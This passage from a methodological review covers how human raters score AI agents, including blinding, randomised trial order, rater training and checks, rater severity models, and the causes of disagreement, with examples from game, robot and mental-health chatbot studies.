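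The method has two main limits. The environment must return to exactly the same state each time, which is fairly easy in a simulation but rarely possible elsewhere. The other player also does nothing after the agent takes over, so the suite can't test two-way conversation or tasks such as handing someone an object. To study conversation, researchers still need live users, but they can record the sessions and have several other people rate each one. This separates rater severity from the difficulty of the conversation, although users may still make the conversation easier for weaker agents.

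### Why annotators marked human players as failures

Human players also attempted the 160 scenarios and scored about 73% on average, while expert players scored close to 100%. To find out what was going wrong, the team reviewed a random sample of 100 attempts that annotators had marked as failures.

| Reason for the failure mark | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Player made no attempt | 25 |
| Player was imprecise or inattentive | 19 |
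| Player ran out of time | 13 |
| Player could not control the character | 2 |
| Annotator marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |
| Annotator was too strict ("rigidity") | 15 |
| Correct verdict was unclear ("ambiguity") | 15 |

The team attributes the last three rows, 41 episodes, to the annotators. Only 11 of these were plain mistakes that more care would have prevented. In the rigid cases, annotators applied a stricter standard than the researchers wanted. Some failed a player for typing an unnecessary message, or for building a row of potted plants with the pots on their sides. Clearer instructions would probably settle most of these. The ambiguous cases often depended on whether an object was pink or off-white, or on how many objects a room contained when some were hard to see. Fixing these requires changing the scenario.

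If all 41 attempts deserved a pass and the sample is typical, the players' average would rise from 73% to about 84%. Most of the shortfall would still come from the players. But the review covered only failures, so it does not show how often annotators passed an attempt they should have failed.

### Human players as a baseline for agents

An agent's score is easier to interpret if the same judges also rate people on the same tasks. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports such a comparison for the first SIMA agent. Experienced players of the space game No Man's Sky attempted a set of tasks, and the judges did not know they were rating people.

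The players succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 34% for the agent and 11% for a version of it that received no instructions. Some of the players' failures seem to come from the judges' strict rule against irrelevant actions. For example, a player told to recharge a mining beam opened the starship menu first. The paper adds that a 100% success rate may be impossible because judges disagree about the more ambiguous tasks.

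The agent's 34% success rate was more than half that of experienced players, so it is a stronger result than it looks against a maximum of 100%. The 11% figure measures how often an agent can pass just by doing something plausible. SIMA 2 has since roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and come close to human players on many tasks, so these results are now of historical interest.

In December 2025, the SIMA Team measured human players with and without the time limits set for its SIMA 2 agent. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and players lost time to inattention, system delays and awkward controls. In games that were new to both, people were more likely to fail because they ran out of time and agents because they explored badly, so similar success rates don't imply similar abilities.

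The team collected five ratings per video because raters do not always agree about success. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five will be right 99% of the time. Extra ratings help less when the episode is unclear. If 60% of all possible raters would pass it, a majority of five will pass it only 68% of the time, and a different five could easily reverse the verdict.

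### Keeping the comparison fair

Every agent should start from the same state, or one of them may get easier tasks. The SIMA researchers do this with saved games. This is harder with a physical robot because somebody has to put each object back. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) had operators restore each layout from reference photographs, and *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) had them match the scene to an overlaid image of the intended starting position. *RoboArena* (2025) collects comparisons from many evaluators. Each evaluator chooses the scene and the task but must closely match the conditions for the two agents in a pair, so comparisons vary but each one remains fair.

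Raters should not know which agent they are watching, since they may be more forgiving of one they built or expect to do well. In robot studies, the person who resets the scene should not know either, because small choices about where to place an object can help or hurt the agent. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robot learning, gave the agents anonymous labels and opened the sealed list of identities only after the session. Hiding identities is harder with text, where an agent may state its name or have a recognisable style. Researchers can remove names from transcripts and check whether the blinding has failed by asking raters at the end to guess which agent was which and seeing if they do much better than chance.

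Trials of different agents should be mixed together in random order. *Mulligan* cites an earlier robot study in which an agent succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in 0 of 8 from identical starting conditions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. If the agent's underlying success rate had stayed the same, a drop that large would happen by chance only about once in 500 times. If the researchers had tested one agent before the change and another after it, they could have wrongly concluded that the first was much better.

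*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a good way to prevent this. The operator runs every agent once from a given starting position, in random order, before moving to the next position, so changes in lighting, equipment wear and the operator's attention affect all the agents about equally. Matching the starting positions is not enough on its own. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, all five agents were tested on the same saved layouts, but two had most of their tests in later sittings, so a change between sittings could still have affected the comparison.

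Researchers should mix the agents' recorded episodes too, because raters get tired and their standards shift. If raters watch all of one agent's episodes before the other's, the shift will look like a difference between the agents. When raters see two episodes side by side, researchers should randomise which one appears on the left.

Raters need the whole recording, because a final screenshot may show a completed booking but not a forbidden change the agent made along the way. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, annotators get the instruction, the grading rules, every action and the screenshots. Even a complete video may leave out something important, as in the Playhouse, where annotators could not always see every object they had to count.

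Researchers must also decide whether raters will see the agent's reasoning. SIMA 2, for example, can reason privately in text before acting. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house, then went there. A rater can tell from the video alone whether the agent reached the correct house. The reasoning helps with questions such as whether the agent chose the house deliberately or happened to walk that way.

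A confident explanation from the agent may persuade raters to pass a poor result. Its written reasoning may also leave out what drove its behaviour. One solution is to have raters score the outcome first, then show them the reasoning and ask about the agent's intentions separately. Raters should not be able to change the first score after reading the reasoning. Whether or not researchers show the reasoning, they should do the same for every agent, so that raters have the same kind of evidence about each.

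### Long transcripts

A rater can watch a short game video several times in a minute. A transcript of an agent working on a computer may contain hundreds of commands, tool outputs and messages, and the decisive mistake may take up one line. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators took about 20 minutes per transcript on customer-service tasks and 30 minutes on coding tasks. If two people each read the same 200 transcripts at 20 minutes per transcript, they spend about 133 hours in total.

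Expert judgements can take longer still. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked three engineers to compare two automated systems that design tests for agents. Each engineer had at least three years of machine learning experience and had built agents. They trained for two hours, with five practice cases and a calibration round to align their standards, and then judged 40 cases without knowing which system had produced which output.

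Cases took 68 minutes on average, so each expert spent about 45 hours on the 40 cases. The instructions set aside 15 to 20 minutes per case for reviewing the agent's code and recorded actions, and the rest for two evaluation plans and their code. They also advised the experts to take breaks.

The experts agreed closely on the separate qualities they judged, with an overall kappa of 0.923, but they disagreed on the overall winner in 8 of the 40 cases. The study had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training explains the high agreement.

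Agreement also depends on the question raters have to answer. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, two annotators agreed on whether the agent had fully completed the task in 89% to 99% of transcripts, depending on the agent. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) gave 22 computer science students the harder task of finding the step where a failed attempt first went wrong. Pairs chose exactly the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. They agreed more often, 66.1% of the time, on which part of the system was responsible.

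The two studies used different agents and tasks, and raters have more room to disagree when choosing among many steps than when answering yes or no. Still, a team that only needs to know whether agents succeed can avoid much of this disagreement by not asking raters where the agents failed.

Software can make the reading easier. According to *Annotrace* (2026), common tools for viewing agent records are not designed for structured human annotation. Annotrace is a workbench that converts records from different systems into one format and lets people attach answers to individual steps. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* asks annotators to cite steps, which also lets a second person check a judgement without rereading the whole record.

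Some teams have a language model read the transcript first. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers 1,794 attempts and more than 63,000 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations. Two people then separately reviewed each failed attempt in full and settled the labels. Their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but both had seen the same draft, so any error they both accepted would count as agreement.

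In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes per transcript and also received a model's verdict. Two groups of reviewers agreed with the model only 64.9% and 59.7% of the time, so they did not simply copy its verdict, but those who agreed may still have been influenced by it. *LongRCA Bench* takes a safer approach by using a model to summarise what happened, which helps annotators navigate the record but does not suggest a cause for the failure. Because a summary can omit the important step, annotators had to base their answers on the original record.

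### Experts or crowdworkers

Raters need to know enough about a task to recognise success. Almost anyone can tell whether a robot has stacked two blocks, but someone who has never played No Man's Sky may not know what a recharged mining beam looks like. This is why the SIMA judges were experienced players.

Experts cost more and are harder to find, so a study that relies on them usually has fewer ratings. A small group of experts may also share a professional habit that ordinary users lack. Programmers are the right people to decide whether code is safe to merge, but travellers are better placed than developers to judge whether a travel planner is pleasant to use.

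A study can use both crowdworkers and experts, for example by having crowdworkers rate tone and clarity while experts check facts and policy violations. Before paying experts to rate every episode, a team can have both groups rate the same small set. If they differ only on episodes that require specialist knowledge, the experts need to see only those. Many transcript studies use trained students and annotators, who fall between the two groups in expertise. Training can teach them to apply detailed rules, but it doesn't give them the experience to notice when a rule is wrong.

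### Testing, training and checking raters

A qualification test screens out people who have misunderstood the task or can't do it. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), participants watch pairs of robot videos and choose the better performance. The first ten pairs have known answers, and anyone who gets fewer than eight right cannot continue. This stops most guessers, since someone who picks at random has about a 5% chance of passing. It is less effective at stopping mediocre raters, because someone who is right 70% of the time still has a 38% chance. It also rejects about 7% of raters who are right 90% of the time.

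Test questions should have answers that any competent rater would accept. SOTOPIA selected crowdworkers partly by how well their scores matched the researchers' own. This works for clear cases, but on debatable ones it selects people who share the researchers' opinions.

Practice with feedback reveals where raters read the rules differently. For *Counsel*, all three annotators labelled the same 15 transcripts before dividing up the rest, and a senior annotator reviewed their later work. Fifteen transcripts are enough to expose a common misunderstanding but too few to measure agreement precisely. *LongRCA Bench* used 100 transcripts for calibration. The team improved how annotators searched and recorded evidence but left the definition of a root cause unchanged. If practice leads a team to change a definition, raters should rescore the earlier episodes or the team should exclude them, because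 their scores were based on the old definition.

Feedback can also teach raters to hide their disagreements. Discussion is useful before the study begins, but raters should score alone during the study. If they discuss each episode and agree on a score first, their matching scores don't show that they would have agreed independently.

Hidden reference episodes catch problems that develop later. The Standardised Test Suite randomly mixes episodes with known verdicts into the ones annotators rate, so the team can see whether accuracy is falling. A few such episodes give only a rough estimate of one rater's accuracy. If a rater gets 18 out of 20 right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The set should include both successes and failures, and raters should not see the same episodes so often that they recognise them.

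Attention checks identify raters who are not watching. Researchers might ask what colour the object was, or have raters type a word that appears halfway through the video. The check should be trivial for anyone who watched, because a hard memory question also removes attentive people with ordinary memories. Passing shows only that the rater was watching, and an attentive rater can still misunderstand what counts as success.

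Written reasons show what a rater noticed and which standard they applied. *RobotArena ∞* has participants describe what each robot did before choosing between them, so a description of the wrong action exposes inattention. Zhou, Woo and colleagues asked experts for a short justification for each quality they judged. Reasons add time to every rating, so a large study might require them only for failures, extreme scores and a random sample of the rest. A crowdworker can also have a language model write a plausible paragraph, but asking for the exact moment in the video gives researchers something to check.

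A fixed fee per episode rewards raters who skim and pays less per hour for difficult episodes. At the speeds reported in *Counsel*, $4 per transcript would come to $12 an hour for customer-service tasks but $8 for coding tasks. Paying by the hour, or setting fees from measured times, prevents this drop in hourly pay. Raters should also be paid for training and qualification tests, even if they fail. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, an independent research ethics committee approved the pay rates for data collection.

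### Careless raters and honest dissenters

Researchers often identify bad raters by how much they disagree with everyone else. This catches people who click at random, but also people who noticed something the others missed or hold a reasonable minority view. Of the 41 Playhouse failures the team attributed to annotators, only 11 were plain mistakes. Filtering by disagreement could not have separated those from the 30 cases of strictness or ambiguity.

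Suppose an agent always does something irrelevant before completing its task. Seven of ten raters pass every episode, and the other three fail every one because of the irrelevant action, so the agent's average score is 70%. If the researchers remove the three dissenters, the score rises to 100% and agreement becomes perfect. By removing them, the researchers have decided that irrelevant actions don't matter, though they may believe they have only cleaned the data.

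Removing disputed episodes causes a similar problem. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical mistake in each failed attempt. The benchmark includes only the 86 attempts for which at least two of them chose the same step, and the paper reports agreement on that set. This filter suits an answer key, which needs one answer per question, but it guarantees that at least one of the three pairs of annotators agrees on every remaining attempt. Pairwise agreement therefore can't fall below 33%, even if the annotators are guessing. The reported figure is a poor guide to how often people would agree on a new transcript, and the filter has probably removed some of the hardest cases.

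It is safer to exclude raters only for failing checks with indisputable answers, such as attention checks and clear reference episodes. Having raters score some episodes twice also helps to distinguish those who disagree with the others from those who are careless. When a dissenting rater is consistent and gives a sensible reason, the researchers should keep the scores and review the rating instructions.

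Researchers should write down their rules for excluding raters before they see which agent is ahead. Otherwise they can adjust the rules, even unintentionally, until the result suits them. They should also report how many raters they excluded and whether the ranking of the agents changes when those raters' scores are included.

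## Why raters give different scores

When two raters disagree about an episode, the right response depends on the reason. If one rater scores more harshly than the other, a statistical correction can help. If the instructions are vague, researchers have to rewrite them, and if the video never shows the crucial object, raters need a better view. None of these fixes will help if the raters want different things from an agent. The scores alone rarely show which cause is responsible, but researchers can usually test for each one.

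| Cause | Trace in the data | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | One rater scores lower by a similar amount on every episode | Give raters the same episodes and compare their means | Clearer anchors or a statistical correction |
| Crowding | One rater's scores bunch in the middle or at the ends of the scale | Include some obviously excellent and terrible episodes | Practice on reference episodes |
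| Halo | One rater's scores for different qualities rise and fall together | Include episodes that are good in one way and bad in another | Separate raters for separate qualities |
| Drift or fatigue | Scores change with position in the sequence | Repeat early episodes later | Random order, shorter sessions |
| Carelessness | A rater contradicts earlier scores in no particular direction | Repeat episodes | Attention checks, more ratings |
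| Vague criteria | Disagreement gathers on one question, and written reasons cite different rules | Rewrite the question for a new group | The clearer question |
| Missing information | Disagreement gathers on certain episodes, and raters are unsure | Add the information | Fuller recordings |
| Different knowledge | Experts and novices split on technical episodes | Explain the relevant facts to some novices | Training or expert raters |
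| Beliefs about AI | Raters cite the same feature for opposite verdicts | Ask beforehand what they expect of AI | Questions about visible behaviour |
| Different values | Raters are sure and consistent, and still disagree after discussion | Rule out the other causes | A chosen standard, or a report of the split |

### Habits of individual raters

Education researchers often describe raters with the many-facet Rasch model, which gives severity and the use of the scale separate terms. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

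log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability that a rater chooses category *k*, θ is the quality of the episode, δ is the difficulty of the question and α is the rater's severity. The threshold τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving from category *k* − 1 to *k*. A severe rater has a positive α in this model but a negative *b* in the model introduced earlier. Suppose θ is 1, δ is 0 and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. When choosing between those two scores, a rater with a severity of 0 will give the 4 about 62% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 about 38%.

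The thresholds should rise along the scale. If they don't, some middle category is never the most likely choice at any level of quality, and the scale has fewer usable points than it appears to. High agreement does not show that raters can use every point. Sachdeva and Boudol found that when nine language models answered questions about hateful comments, the thresholds for the question on violence were out of order, even though the models agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758). Human raters' thresholds were also out of order for a question on genocide, and the researchers who built the scale cut that question's five answers to two.

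Crowding scores toward the middle of the scale is easy to miss because it may barely change a rater's mean. If most raters give three episodes 2, 5 and 9, a rater who avoids the ends might give them 4, 5 and 6. The means are close, but this rater will report a much smaller gap between a good agent and a bad one. Adding a constant to the rater's scores would correct severity, but it would leave that gap unchanged.

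A halo effect occurs when one impression affects every score, for instance when raters give an agent higher marks for accuracy because it is polite. Correlated scores are weak evidence of it, since a capable agent may be both polite and accurate. Episodes in which a polite agent gives a wrong answer are a better test.

Raters can also become more or less severe as they work, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that this drift needs monitoring. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether a rhetorical device in research papers was annoying. One found 5.6% of cases from recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the change looks more like a new standard than tiredness. Because the items came in random order, the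 shift affected all groups of papers alike and did less harm to comparisons between groups than to the absolute rates.

Tired raters may start repeating the same answer. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) counted how many identical labels each of three annotators gave in a row. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. For two of the annotators, runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. This suggests fatigue, but a change in the material can also lengthen runs. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5, and it rises to about 1.8 if one label makes up 60% of the items and the others 20% each. Researchers should therefore check the mix of labels before attributing longer runs to fatigue.

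Early ratings can also be poor. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) analysed 100 people's ratings of ten odours in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. The raters' ability to tell odours apart, on an index where the average is about 1, rose from 0.86 at the first odour to about 1.10 at the eighth or ninth, then dipped slightly. Having raters score a few practice episodes first would keep most of this warm-up effect out of the results. The model also has a term for carry-over, in which a strong episode makes the rater harsher or more lenient on the next one. Some raters had large carry-over estimates, but even those were too uncertain to rule out zero.

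### Asking the same rater twice

If raters disagree with their own earlier scores, a difference between two raters may not reflect a real disagreement. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rescored some of their images after five months. Their old and new scores had a rank correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators.

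If we treat these figures as rough shares of the variation, about 0.21 comes from inconsistency within a person and 0.12 from lasting differences between people. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent disagreement would remain if one person had rated everything twice. The split is approximate, partly because a correlation ignores how harshly each person rates. The six annotators were also those who had labelled the most images, so others may be less consistent.

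A rater may also change a score after looking more carefully. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated a set of images again after six months, and the two rounds agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54. Several scores fell because the annotator now noticed faults such as a misused cane or an unconvincing guide dog. For agent recordings, this kind of inconsistency calls for more viewing time or a list of things to check.

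The interval between the two ratings is a compromise, because raters may remember their first answer after an hour and may have learned something after months of work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts before and after a main round of work. This design suits the study of learning, but it does not separate the effects of learning from raters' inconsistency.

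The direction of the changes helps to separate random slips from a changed standard, which would push most of the changes one way. In the study of annoying phrases, the annotators kept their label on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats. The annotator who kept 61 switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, a balance that random slips produce.

### Unclear questions and missing information

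Vague criteria and missing information both lower agreement, but rewriting the question fixes only vague criteria. Asking raters how sure they are can help distinguish the two problems. Raters who lack information tend to be unsure, while those who interpret a vague rule differently may each feel certain. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judged whether one sentence followed from another and could choose several labels if they were undecided. They chose only one in 83% of responses, so most of the variation was between people who had each settled on an answer.

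In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) used a rating tool that measures each person's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between people. If raters are unsure about a case, the researchers add context. If raters are sure but disagree, a new group discusses the case and writes guidelines for it. Chen and Zhang tried this procedure on two tasks, judging how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is.

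In the 10% of cases with the most uncertainty, adding context reduced uncertainty by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. In the 10% with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Adding context to every case raised disagreement slightly, by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments, perhaps because people who understand a comment better can form firmer opposing views of it. A team that copies the procedure should also have people rerate some extreme cases without added context or new guidelines, since extreme measurements tend to move closer to the average when repeated.

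Raters sometimes disagree because the request to the agent is vague. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied cases in which annotators preferred different answers from a language model. In one, a user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes what such a server does, and the other displays a command prompt and waits. Both readings are reasonable, so an annotator has to guess which one the user meant. The researchers traced about a fifth of the disagreements they examined to vague requests.

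The layout of the rating screen can change answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found this when people labelled offensive language and hate speech, and suggests that asking about both at once may make people look too hard for differences between them. A team can test its own questions by giving two versions to randomly chosen halves of the raters. If raters agree more on the new version, the team should check why, because a rule such as "always fail an agent that asks a question" would raise agreement by stopping raters from using their judgement. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) makes a similar point about labelling video, where higher agreement may mean less arbitrary variation or the loss of meaningful differences.

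### Discussion after independent scoring

Discussion can show whether raters disagree because one of them missed something. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) designed a discussion procedure for crowdworkers, who judged whether product reviews were sarcastic or whether a text stated a particular relation. Each worker first classified ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence and recorded their confidence. The software then formed groups of three so that each case had exactly one dissenter. After two rounds of written discussion, each worker privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable".

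To protect the test from social pressure, workers used pseudonyms and could not see one another's final answers before giving their own. Those with few disagreements got other texts to classify, so nobody could save work by guessing what the majority would say. Workers also chose among six reasons for a disagreement, including a fuzzy definition, missing context and an easily missed detail, which call for different remedies.

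Discussion made workers' answers more accurate, but whether they could resolve a disagreement depended partly on its cause. If one rater didn't notice that an agent opened the wrong file, another can show them that moment in the recording. But if both noticed and only one thinks it was harmless, discussion may not settle the disagreement, since neither has to be wrong. Researchers should still measure agreement on the scores raters gave before discussion.

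*VariErr NLI* (2024) uses written explanations instead of conversation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. After annotators had rejected some of their own labels, each pair still had an average of 1.50 different labels, which fell to 1.28 when colleagues' judgements also counted. The disagreement therefore included both error and real variation. An annotator withdrawing a label is good evidence of a mistake, but rejection by colleagues is weaker evidence because a majority can reject a reasonable minority view.

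### Knowledge and beliefs about AI

*Who and What?* (2026) found that labels may vary more because of how individuals react to particular items than because of annotators' characteristics alone. The odour study's results are consistent with this. Adding interactions between odours and raters, and letting each odour's effect vary by question, improved the model's predictive score from 11,159 to 9,660 (lower is better). Adding order effects improved it only to 9,646.

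*Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) studied how people decide whether a video game character moves like a human. The character had to jump from an island to the main map and reach a goal. Crowdworkers watched two videos side by side, one of a human player and one of an AI agent, and chose the one that "navigates more like a human would in the real world". They then explained their choice and said how certain they were. Each crowdworker saw six pairs in random order and was not told which videos showed the AI.

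The researchers tested three agents, each with its own judges. Two came from earlier work and had learned to reach the goal quickly, with no incentive to look human. They swung the camera wildly and ran into walls. The third, which the researchers built, also lost points in training for sudden camera turns, collisions and slow movement, and could turn by smaller angles. All three reached the goal in about the same time, so judges could not identify the AI by its skill.

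| Agent | Judges | Median share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent, game data only | 50 | 83% |
| Earlier agent, game data and images | 50 | 83% |
| New agent with smoother movement | 92 | 50% |

With the new agent, the judges' median accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. The middle half of the judges scored between 33% and 67%, as they would by guessing, so any groups who were reliably right or reliably wrong were probably small. Judges were far less accurate with the new agent than with the first of the earlier ones but about as certain, so a rater's confidence is a poor guide to whether the rater is right.

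To learn what judges were looking for, two researchers coded 395 explanations from the studies of the new agent and the second earlier agent. They used six codes: smooth movement, pursuit of the goal, avoiding collisions, responding to the surroundings, intuition, and comparison with the judge's own play. Their average kappa was 0.78 on the 99 explanations that both coded.

Smoothness came up most often, making up 40% of the codes for behaviour that judges thought was human and about 49% of those for behaviour they thought was artificial. Most judges associated people with smooth, purposeful movement and AI with jerky movement, but some interpreted the same features the opposite way. One judge took bumping into a wall as a sign of a human, because people get distracted and look away.

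Milani and colleagues compared judges who got more than 80% of their choices right with the other judges. The two groups mentioned smoothness equally often, but the accurate judges more often cited it as a sign of a human, and the less accurate judges as a sign of a machine. The researchers suggest the less accurate judges expected AI to move more perfectly than people do. This would explain why two attentive people could see the same smooth turn and choose different videos.

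The evidence for that explanation is indirect, because nobody asked the judges what they believed about AI. Accuracy also depended on which agent a judge saw. Someone who looked for jerky movement would do well against the earlier agents and poorly against the new one, regardless of their insight into people. The researchers found no difference between the two agents in the codes that judges used, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. Asking judges about their expectations before the first video would test the explanation directly.

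Familiarity with action games or with this particular game had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy, and explained between 1% and 6% of the variation in it. The researchers think this is because everybody knows how people walk and run. They expect familiarity to matter more in the full game, which includes fights and tactics.

Judges also interpreted the question differently. One ruled out a character because the jump would have badly hurt a real person, while others considered how a player would handle the controls. Of 53 explanations checked, 11 clearly concerned game players, two clearly concerned movement in the real world, and 40 were unclear. The researchers suspect that asking about gaming experience beforehand steered judges towards thinking about game players. They recommend asking both questions, one about game players and one about real-world movement, so that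 judges notice the difference.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how much hiring and training experts reduces disagreement between raters. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from attention difficulties to suicidal thoughts, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered each message, giving 360 responses.

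Three certified psychiatrists scored every response on eight qualities, each on a five-point scale with a written description of every point. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each response, and produced 8,640 scores. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

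The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was between 0.087 and 0.295. On every scale, 5 is the best score.

| Quality | ICC, one rater | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
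| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical help and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where their scores deviated by about 0.60 points on average. They disagreed least about attention difficulties, at 0.46 points.

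In the interviews, each rater described a different priority. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it could not. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Rater C stressed that users differ in culture and circumstances that a model cannot see. For boundaries, A was satisfied if the response did not pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help, but C gave high marks only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

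Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies and that further calibration would not resolve it. On boundaries, C's explanation matches the scores closely, but the wording of the scale could also explain the disagreement. A 2 means the response has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A response with no disclaimer that sensibly refers the user to a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A seems to have based it on the referral. Asking about disclaimers and referrals separately would show how much of the 1.69-point gap comes from the wording.

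On the scale the psychiatrists used, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C's high harm scores show that C considered the responses safer than the other two raters did. The paper instead treats those scores as a sign that C saw more danger. C was strict about boundaries and empathy but lenient about harm, so no single correction for strictness would fit. If researchers raised all of C's scores by 0.55 points, the gap between A's and C's overall scores, C's averages for harm would go above 5.

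Some of the low coefficients may exaggerate the disagreement. Most responses scored well on harm, and such a narrow spread of scores can lower a coefficient even when raters mostly agree. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes the same effect with two AI raters, whose ICC was low on some qualities although they usually gave identical scores. The psychiatrists' boundary scores have a negative Krippendorff's alpha (−0.203), which the researchers interpret as one rater scoring high when the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative simply because some raters score much more harshly than others, and the small positive ICC suggests that the raters did not rank the responses in opposite orders.

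The scores also show signs of a halo effect. Scores for the likelihood and severity of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly separated the two. Empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.901 for B but only 0.051 for C. The figure for C is not very informative, because C gave nearly every response a 2 for boundaries, which left little variation to correlate with empathy.

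The study shows that certified experts who have trained together on a detailed rubric can still disagree badly. It had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show that training is useless. The psychiatrists also scored each response only once, so the study did not measure how consistent each of them was. There was only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so differences between the philosophies cannot be separated from differences between the three individuals.

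Other experts have agreed much more closely, such as the engineers who judged separate qualities of automated test designs after two hours of training. Training probably works best where a profession already has a shared standard to teach. Psychiatry often lacks one, and Jafari and colleagues cite trials in which agreement between clinicians diagnosing the same patients ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder.

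### Error or information

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement as error around a correct answer, which more ratings will average out. This is often reasonable, because raters miss things and many agent tasks have a right outcome, such as booking the requested flight. Averaging can also work when raters agree on the direction of an effect but not its size. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored simulated consultations with only moderate reliability (an ICC of 0.53 to 0.57). The AI's lead over the human audiologists ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points depending on the rater, but all four put it ahead. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI won 107 of 115 times.

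The opposing view is that disagreement often reflects real differences among people. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should not discard this information, since a case may be subjective or have several plausible answers. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged in 39% and 24% of cases in two collections of comparisons between model responses. They examined samples of these disagreements and assigned each one or more causes. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in one collection and 44% in the other, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. Few of the causes look like carelessness, although the researchers inferred them from reading the responses, and a difference in length does not prove that length decided the annotator's choice.

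Zhang and colleagues found that the standard reward models used in training favoured one response almost as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. If 60 out of 100 users want an agent to ask before it acts and 40 want it to go ahead, a model trained on majority votes may learn that asking is better. Their alternative model predicts a range of reactions to each response and was better at distinguishing cases where people disagreed from cases where they agreed.

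Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 for boundaries gives a 3, which reflects a standard that neither psychiatrist holds. An average can be meaningful if the raters are a fair sample of the people whose opinion matters, because it then estimates how satisfied those people are overall. Three experts chosen for their different backgrounds are not such a sample.

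Some disagreement in a dataset can be error and some can be informative, so the purpose of the study should determine how to treat it. A study of whether an agent completed a factual task should treat most disagreement as error and try to remove it. A comparison of two agents can average the scores if the raters favour the same agent, but if they favour different ones, it should report the split as a result. A certifying body has to choose its standard before rating starts. A rater who then applies a different standard is making an error for the purposes of the test, even if that standard is sensible.

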